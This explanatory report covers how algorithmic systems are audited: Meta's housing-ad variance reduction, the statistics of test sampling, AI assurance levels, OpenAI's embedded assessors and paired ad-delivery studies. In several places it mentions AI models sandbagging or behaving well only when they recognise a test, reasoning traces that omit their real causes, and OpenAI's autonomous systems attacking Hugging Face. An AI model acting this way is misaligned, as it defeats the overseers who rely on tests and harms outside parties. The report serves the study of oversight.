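2. A sample can give a different coverage figure from the full audience. For sex at the 5 percent limit, coverage was 79.43 percent in the full audience and averaged 78.85 percent in Meta's samples, so in this case sampling made Meta look slightly worse.
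3. Meta adds random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work back to one person's estimated race. On average this hardly changed the variance, but one ad's figure ranged from 3.12 to 14.07 percent over the 30 runs. On identical data, the same ad could pass the stricter limit or fail both.
4. The results depend on the probability at which Meta assigns a user to a racial group. Raising it from 50 to 60 percent lowered the average variance, so Meta had not picked the more flattering of the two.
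5. Some of Meta's samples were smaller than it had requested, although more than 99.9 percent exceeded the expected minimum.
6. Some impressions dropped out of the calculation, for example because the user's sex was unknown or too few people lived in the area to estimate race.

Guidehouse calculated the largest effect that the small samples and missing impressions could have had on coverage, and found it was smaller than the margin by which Meta had exceeded the targets.

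Guidehouse was less demanding about some of Meta's other choices. It accepted the sampling partly because the January 2023 agreement provides for it, and the 50 percent cutoff because banks and regulators use similar ones. It did examine when the noise might raise coverage. This could happen if many ads sat just above a limit, but they didn't in the real data. It could also happen if many ads had very low counts, because Meta replaces any count that the noise has made negative with zero. Guidehouse judged that adjustment reasonable because an ad can't have negative impressions and the practice is standard.

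Imana and colleagues complain that Meta did not disclose, even to the reviewer, how strong its privacy protection was. Guidehouse's report, however, says that the January 2023 agreement defines the settings. Outsiders whose measurements disagree with Meta's still can't easily tell whether the privacy noise explains the difference.

### Running the same ad twice

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, ran their own ads, which Guidehouse didn't do. They worked as ordinary advertisers with only black-box access. They adapted the paired-ad method that earlier researchers had used to show bias in ad delivery, running each ad once with the VRS and once without it.

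The researchers used ads for things other than housing and labeled one copy of each as a housing ad, which Meta doesn't object to. They couldn't use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label those and may reject an unlabeled copy. The six ads were for golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product and a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women. They tested each ad for both race and sex on three audiences, which gave 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

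The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records. Each audience had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad but not their race. For the race tests, the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so that a viewer's region revealed their race.

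The VRS reduced variance from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 race comparisons, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. There was less variance to reduce for sex, where it was already below 5 percent without the VRS in 15 of 18 comparisons. Some ads would therefore have met the limits anyway, so not all the coverage in Meta's compliance reports can be credited to the VRS.

The two copies in each pair differed in more than the housing label. Imana and colleagues sent them to different lists of people so that they wouldn't compete with each other in Meta's auctions, but this meant that they may have faced different rival advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem without removing it. Region and race also varied together. Earlier researchers had dealt with that by swapping the regions and running everything again, but Imana and colleagues skipped this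 step to save money, since an earlier study had found that it made little difference. They also inferred from public statements that the label switches the VRS on, so the measured effect would include any other change that Meta makes to ads with the label.

The weakest point is the eligible ratio, which outsiders can't see. The researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of their VRS ads, which gave 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, and 45 percent male and 55 percent female. This method is somewhat circular, because ads are likely to fall close to their own average. If the VRS missed the true ratio by the same amount every time, the test would not detect the error.

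Some independent evidence supports the estimate. Meta could match only some of the voters to accounts, and the matched audience was about 43 percent Black and 45 percent male, close to the estimated ratios. The fall in racial variance was also large and appeared in every pair, which different competitors would be unlikely to produce by chance.

### Fewer people for the same money

The VRS copies reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02 percent. A $20 ad that would otherwise have reached 1,000 people would reach about 900. Guidehouse could not have found the cost increase, because Meta gives it no cost data.

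The researchers also labelled the hair-product ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad, two categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS. With the housing label, 43 to 44 percent of impressions went to Black users. With the employment and credit labels, 55 to 60 percent did, not much below the 60 to 65 percent without a label. Variance stayed above 10 percent.

This was only one ad on three audiences, so it can't show how employment and credit ads perform in general. But the system worked much better in the category where Meta had legal targets. Meta was free to apply looser limits elsewhere, and Imana and colleagues want it to publish the limits it uses.

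### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues also object to the settlement's terms themselves. One problem is that variance is calculated from impressions, so repeat views by the same person count. If the eligible ratios are equal, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They recommend calculating variance from reach, the number of different people who see the ad. Reach would better measure access to housing, since someone who has already seen a flat advertised gains little from seeing it again.

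Coverage also gives every ad the same weight. An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets on small ads and let the largest ones miss. To see how much this could matter, the researchers took almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, leaving out any with fewer than 300 impressions. The ads had about 1.3 billion impressions between them. An 81 percent coverage target lets 19 percent of ads miss the limit. If those are the largest 19 percent, the calculation is:

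1.03 billion ÷ 1.3 billion ≈ 78.9%

If Meta left out 19 percent of ads at random, it would exempt about 19 percent of impressions from the limit. Under the 61 percent target for race, leaving out the largest 39 percent of ads would exempt 90.3 percent of impressions.

The calculation assumes that a few large ads dominate housing advertising as they do political advertising. The researchers say this is consistent with data Meta has published about its advertisers. They don't claim that Meta neglects large ads, and the Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads. Coverage in Guidehouse's figures was also higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group with at least 300. This is only mildly reassuring, because an ad with 1,001 impressions is still tiny.

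The researchers propose setting separate coverage targets for different sizes of ad, and having the reviewer compare the impressions and spending of ads that meet the limits with those of ads that don't. Guidehouse already has the impressions for each ad, so it could compare those without new data.

Their remaining objection is about levelling down, which means making groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the others. Suppose an ad reaches 500 women and 300 men, each of whom sees it once, and the eligible ratios are equal. Its variance is 12.5 percent. If the ad reached 290 women and 290 men instead, the variance would be zero, but fewer women and fewer men would see it.

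Something like this happened with the hair-product ad. In four of its six pairs, the VRS copy reached fewer people in both groups compared. In another, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain as many. Six pairs for one product are weak evidence about housing, but the settlement does not prohibit this outcome. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring the VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the ordinary system would, or making Meta bear part of the cost.

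The researchers used a cruder method to test whether the loss was avoidable or, as Meta could argue, the result of any correction to a system that already optimizes for the cheapest clicks. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 VRS campaign. Over 36 comparisons, the split budget nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

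Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and the researchers don't present splitting the budget as a finished solution. They also knew each voter's race from public records. Most advertisers don't have that information, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself using its own estimates of race. Still, after this result, it is hard to argue that fairer delivery requires a smaller audience.

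### The 2026 settlement over teenagers

Meta's newer settlement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, over alleged harm to children, also provides for an outside reviewer. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor will check how Meta carries out the settlement's terms and can raise concerns directly with the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main terms, which a judge had approved by August 27. They include a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook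 and Instagram, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours. The term most like the housing targets requires Meta to be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart within a year, with set thresholds for accuracy. An auditor could confirm that most of the other features work without learning whether teenagers are better off, although Meta has also promised to keep measuring how often they are exposed to potentially harmful experiences. The new auditor will have far more access than Guidehouse did, but the public may not see its reports. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep them confidential, whereas the Justice Department published Guidehouse's.

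## What auditors are allowed to see and how sure they can be

Guidehouse could check Meta's calculations, but it had to trust the impression counts Meta used in them. Most auditors of AI systems have to accept some information without checking it. How much they can conclude depends on what the auditee lets them see and how many cases they test. Even an auditor with full access has time to test only a tiny share of what people might do with a system.

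### What each kind of access can answer

With black-box access, an auditor can give the system inputs and observe its outputs, much as a customer can. White-box access adds the model's internals. These include its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it handles a particular input. An auditor may also get to read documents, interview staff or examine the training data. For hiring software that scores résumés, the possibilities look like this:

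| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the score fall when only the name on the résumé changes? | Why does it fall? |
| White-box | Does the model work out an applicant's sex from a résumé that doesn't state it? | Do recruiters follow the scores? |
| Documents | Did the vendor record a gap between men and women before launch? | Did the engineers do what the documents describe? |
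| Staff | Which tests did the team drop, and why? | How often does the fault occur? |
| Training data | Did the employer's past decisions favour men? | Did the model learn to do the same? |

An auditor with white-box access could train a small program to guess each applicant's sex from the model's activations. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the activations contain information about sex. This doesn't prove that the information affects the score, but the auditor can then alter those activations and check whether the score changes, which nobody can do without access to the model's internals.

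Different kinds of access are most useful together. If a vendor states in its documentation that it removed names before training, an auditor who also has the training data can check the claim by searching the data for names.

AI developers often grant something between black-box and white-box access. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often don't show customers the full text. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), several outside organisations could read this reasoning when they tested GPT-5. That allowed them to identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. A black-box tester would see only a low score and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. The reasoning can also mislead auditors, because a model can leave out whatever actually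 led to its answer.

OpenAI also gave cybersecurity and biosecurity testers versions of the model with and without its safeguards. If a model refuses 100 dangerous requests out of 100, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking its answers. A model that has the knowledge could reveal it once somebody finds a way around the safeguards.

Some experiments are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results, not to repeat the experiment, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Such reviewers can find flaws in an experiment's design, but they depend on the company's account of what happened.

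Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment whose hardware can prove which code it is running. After both organizations approved the code, AVERI sent in the test questions and Google sent in the model's weights. Both were encrypted, so neither organization saw what the other had sent. This was still a black-box test, since AVERI learned only how the model answered.

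### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance when they report on something other than a company's accounts, such as its carbon emissions or its compliance with a rule. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives an opinion that the company complied "in all material respects", where "material" means important enough to affect a reader's decisions. For limited assurance, the auditor does considerably less, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the company failed to comply. Neither level is a guarantee, and the profession doesn't define either as a percentage.

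A vendor might claim to test every new version of its hiring software for bias. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the head of testing, read the policy and look at a few recent test reports. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might pick 30 versions at random from the vendor's release history, ask for the test report on each, and rerun some of the tests. If the vendor had failed to test one version in ten, the interview would probably not reveal it, but the random sample would include at least one untested version about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96).

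The auditor has to draw that sample from the release history, not from a list of tests the vendor provides, because every version on the vendor's list will have a test report.

### What 300 clean tests can show

Checking whether a vendor ran its tests is much easier than checking whether a system ever fails. Say an auditor gives a chatbot 300 test prompts and it handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of that result is

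(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1 percent, this comes to 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent. An auditor who wants 95 percent confidence can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1 percent, the chatbot would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

The true failure rate may be far lower, perhaps zero. But a chatbot that fails once in every thousand uses, or about 1,000 times in a million, would also pass all 300 tests about 74 percent of the time.

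After *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate the auditor can't rule out is about 3/*n*. To show that a system fails no more than 100 times in a million uses, the auditor therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, and to show that it fails no more than once in a million, about three million. A single failure among the original 300 tests would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

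The formula assumes that each test gives new information. If the 300 prompts are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the chatbot treats all ten wordings alike, the auditor has effectively run only 30 tests. The limit is then nearly 10 percent.

It also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose 2 percent of real conversations are very long, and the chatbot fails in a fifth of those but never in short ones. It will fail 4,000 times in a million conversations, but an auditor who tests only short conversations will never see a failure, even after a million tests. Simulated users of a social media feed raise the same doubt, because real people may behave differently.

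Auditors can also be misled by a model that recognises tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. If a model recognises 270 of 300 tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 give evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The auditor usually won't know which tests those are or how few there are.

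Records of real use avoid much of this, because they contain prompts from actual users and no test for the model to detect. Only the developer has those records. After a certain point, a black-box auditor would learn more from the developer's logs than from running another thousand prompts.

### AI Assurance Levels

Accountants use two degrees of assurance, which weren't designed for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors examine and how sure they can be.

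At AAL-1, the highest level that outside assessments had reached by January 2026, auditors mainly assess the properties of a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they must take even less for granted and cover the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

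The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. Technical and organisational obstacles still prevent audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4, so the paper calls for leading companies to try out methods for these levels.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include model internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and figures on how the company divides up its computing power. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them.

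Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest.

Even AAL-4 wouldn't remove the sampling problem, because a company can be completely honest with its auditors and still not know how often its model fails. If the company has run only 300 relevant tests, the auditors can confirm that it ran them and that the model passed them all, but they still can't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent.

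### OpenAI's four assessors

In 2025, outside assessors typically tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Its contracts required them to keep confidential whatever they learned from an unreleased model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes deeper access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested the participating companies' most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning, though each company approved which non-public information could appear in the report.

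Pressure to give auditors more access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model couldn't have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access to some of its internal material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each assignment.

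- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is to have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims. These are that training hasn't encouraged such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and that the models' reasoning would give it away.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.
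- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will analyse model internals to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes along.

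Of the assignments, Goodfire's has the clearest white-box access and is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' full reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents about OpenAI's safety arguments. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace, and has to approve each member of the team.

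### What the assessors can publish

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the evidence for such a finding may well be confidential, so readers could be left with a conclusion they can't check. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions made a meaningful difference.

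OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows for disclosure periods, under which the company can ask to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before the public reads about them. A delay makes sense when a finding would help attackers, but it could also mean that a report comes out after OpenAI has replaced the model it covers.

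The rules on conversations with staff are tighter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when employees who aren't on a pre-approved list approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule protects trade secrets, but an employee with a complaint about management might reasonably keep quiet because of it.

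Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the unreleased model in this pilot. The public will still learn what access Transluce asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work and can hear Transluce's complaints about access.

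### Whether this is auditing

Most of the work uses no outside standard. OpenAI's policy, as Constantin describes it, relies on safety claims, which are specific, testable assertions about a model, and on safety cases, which combine those claims to argue that the company is managing a risk adequately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove the developer's claims. The one outside standard that Transluce mentions, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which assessors work, not how a model should behave.

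Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, an audit needs stated expectations, but they don't have to be written by an outsider, so an assessment against a company's own claims can qualify. Apollo's assignment fits this definition best because it has an identified target, four claims to check and two public reports to write. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is closer to an investigation, because METR is searching for problems the company may have missed. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's methods without a set standard for how good a test has to be.

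Even Apollo's claims are less precise than a standard such as a minimum selection rate for women. One is that "strong" tests don't bring out the bad behaviour. Apollo's own tests could disprove that by bringing it out, but if they don't, someone still has to judge whether the tests were strong enough. The claim about internal use is clearer, but it covers everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company, so to check this Apollo would need all the records or a good sample of them.

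Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. She says AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure the risk, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to do well on that test. She would rather have outsiders investigate important questions and publish as much evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the companies and the quality of the investigators' work.

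An investigation doesn't end in a pass or a fail, which a regulator or a customer may find unsatisfying, but a pass would mean little if nobody could say what would count as failing. Cotra's argument is much stronger for broad claims about risk than for narrow promises. An auditor can already check, for example, whether a company ran a particular test that it promised to run before release.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set itself for AI that speeds up AI research. It is useful to have this disagreement in public, though METR did not reach a definite finding on whether the threshold had been crossed, even with extensive non-public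 data.

### The dispute over "employee-level" access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR quotes several people who think the November programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because it shows outsiders what they have failed to ask about.

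Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what such work involves, though he also has reason to be angry with OpenAI. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil the promise.

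OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

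The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Whether the assessors have enough access is a separate question that depends on what they want to establish. Transluce may not need Slack to judge the quality of a set of tests, but Apollo could well need it to find out whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed a model misbehaving and not reported it.

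Anthropic's terms for METR, set out in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), are more generous. Six METR staff get employee-like access, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, although it can require some redactions. Anthropic did have a veto over a review that METR had begun under earlier terms, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

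By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about what their agreement covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If Meinke is right, Apollo might still learn something about whether that part of the training encouraged bad behaviour, but it would have almost no basis for judging the claim that OpenAI's models have never tried to work against the company during internal use.

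## Finding the factors behind a negative impact

An auditor who finds that a system fails a criterion usually doesn't yet know why. The hiring software that put forward 90 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women may have learned from biased decisions, or it may penalise career breaks, which women take more often. It's also possible that the employer's job ad attracted experienced men and inexperienced women, in which case the software could be ranking applicants accurately. All three explanations fit the figures, but each requires a different fix.

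A negative impact can have more than one cause. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* separates bias in what a model predicts from bias in how it makes the prediction. In one of its examples, a stroke model used colon cancer screening as a predictor. Screening has no bearing on strokes, but people who get screened use a lot of health care, so the model may work worse for people who seldom see a doctor. An auditor who compared only error rates could not tell whether the problem was a bad predictor or a badly chosen prediction target.

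Auditors usually start with cheap methods that suggest where to look, then run experiments on whatever they suspect.

### Breaking the results down

Suppose the auditor sorts the 400 applicants by whether they have had a career break:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 90 of 180 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Career break | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| All applicants | 90 of 200 (45%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

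Among applicants without a career break, men and women do equally well. The whole gap comes from the applicants with breaks, of whom 80 are women and 20 are men. The software could still be at fault, since rejecting everyone with a career break excludes four times as many women as men. It may also be reacting to something else about these applicants, such as less experience or older qualifications, rather than to the break itself.

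The context in which a system is used can matter as much as the group a person belongs to. If the impact ratio was 0.9 until May and 0.6 afterwards, the auditor should find out what changed in May. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites research in which models that predict deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. A single accuracy figure for all patients would hide this difference.

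The more ways an auditor divides the data, the more likely a striking result will appear by chance. An auditor who checks 20 unrelated subgroups using a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will get at least one false alarm about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Auditors can guard against this by rechecking any surprising subgroup on new data.

### Splitting a gap into composition and treatment

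When groups use a service in different ways, an auditor can calculate how much of a gap goes with that difference. Suppose a lender takes applications at its branches (channel X) and through an app (channel Y):

| | Share applying at X | Approval rate at X | Share applying at Y | Approval rate at Y | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Group B | 40% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.32 |

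The gap is 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of groups A and B that use a channel, and *p* and *q* their approval rates there. Adding up over both channels,

gap = Σ (*a* − *b*) × *p* + Σ *b* × (*p* − *q*)

The first sum is composition, the part that goes with group A's greater use of the branches:

(0.8 − 0.4) × 0.6 + (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12

The second is treatment, the part that remains between people who use the same channel:

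0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10

Economists and demographers have long used this kind of calculation, but the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice. The formula weights composition by group A's approval rates, and an auditor could equally well use group B's. Both choices give 0.12 here because group B's approval rate is 0.1 lower than group A's in each channel. If group B's approval rate at the branches were 0.3, the total gap would be 0.30, and composition would account for 0.12 of it using group A's rates but 0.04 using group B's.

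Neither part identifies a cause. "Treatment" covers every difference between the groups within a channel, including any difference in income or debt, so the 0.10 could arise without discrimination. The lender may also be responsible for the "composition" part, for example if it closed branches where group B lives.

By the same arithmetic, if 80 percent of group B applied at a branch, its overall approval rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.44. That holds only if the people who switched were approved at the same rate as the group B applicants who already use branches. They might not be if people with weaker applications prefer the app. To find out, the lender could randomly assign willing applicants to a branch or the app.

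### Running ads that differ in one feature

In a paired test, the auditor changes one factor and keeps everything else as similar as possible. The best-known paired tests of algorithms are studies of Facebook's ads from 2019 to 2024. The earlier ones are out of date because Meta has since changed how it delivers housing and job ads.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's delivery could skew an ad's audience when the advertiser's targeting did not. They ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. Targeting, rival advertisers and the time of day therefore affected every ad alike, and they could vary the remaining features one at a time.

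In a separate test, the researchers varied only the daily ad budget, from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent male at very low budgets and less than 45 percent male at high ones. This fits an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach and that advertisers with small budgets therefore lose more of the auctions to show them ads.

With equal budgets, an ad for bodybuilding reached an audience over 75 percent male, and an ad for cosmetics reached one over 90 percent female. To find out which part of the ads caused this skew, the researchers stripped both down to a web link and a blank picture. The audience was then 48 percent male for the bodybuilding ad and 40 percent male for the cosmetics ad. Adding headlines and text made little difference, but adding the pictures brought back the full skew.

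Two results count against the explanation that Facebook showed the bodybuilding ad to more men because more men clicked on it. When the researchers swapped the pictures on ads that had been running for six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although click rates had hardly changed. The researchers also made some pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a white square while software could still read the image. Among all US users, ads with invisible "masculine" pictures reached audiences about 60 percent male, against about 45 percent for invisible "feminine" ones. Since users couldn't see any difference, Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures itself.

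Ali and colleagues then advertised real jobs and homes. The audience for lumber job ads was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female, and the audience for ads for jobs at taxi companies was 75 percent Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51 to 72 percent Black. The text, picture and link all differed between these ads, so the results show that content affected delivery but not which part of the content did. We also can't infer from them how Facebook delivered other companies' ads for similar jobs.

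### Holding qualifications constant

Facebook may show a lumberjack ad mostly to men because more men are qualified for the job. US employment law permits preferences based on genuine job requirements, so that skew might be lawful. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have workforces with different gender makeups. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The study also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller.

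They ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn for three audiences, which gave nine comparisons per platform. To check whether chance could explain a difference, they calculated

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are women's shares of the two ads' audiences, *s* is their share of both audiences combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the audience sizes. If there is no real difference, *Z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 percent of the time. In one LinkedIn run, women made up 233 of 474 viewers of the Domino's ad (49.2 percent) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54.5 percent). The size of *Z* is 1.59, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

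On Facebook, all nine comparisons passed the threshold, and the skew was in the same direction as the sex imbalance in the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one did, narrowly and in the opposite direction. Nine tests would produce at least one false alarm about 37 percent of the time, so that result is weak evidence of skew. LinkedIn could still have a modest skew. In one set of runs, it withheld the locations of 31 to 43 percent of viewers, so the researchers could not infer their sex. With the viewers who remained in the Domino's example, a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points would not have reached the threshold.

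The advertiser's goal also affected the gap. The researchers first asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, such as by applying. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gap shrank for all three kinds of job but remained significant in at least two of the three audiences for each. The advertiser's choice therefore seems to add to a skew that the platform produces anyway. The evidence on the goal is somewhat weaker than the rest because the two sets of ads ran at different times.

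People with similar qualifications may not be equally interested in a job. If women were more interested than men in working for Instacart, an algorithm that predicts clicks would show them more Instacart ads. The test can't distinguish an accurate prediction of interest from a stereotype learned from old data, but both limit which jobs people hear about.

### The education ads

Audits like these supported the legal action that led to Meta's Variance Reduction System, which covered housing, employment and credit ads but not education ads.

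*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes tests run between April 2023 and April 2024. Black students made up 25 percent of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $50, aimed at 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. They inferred viewers' race from their region, then repeated each test with the regions reversed.

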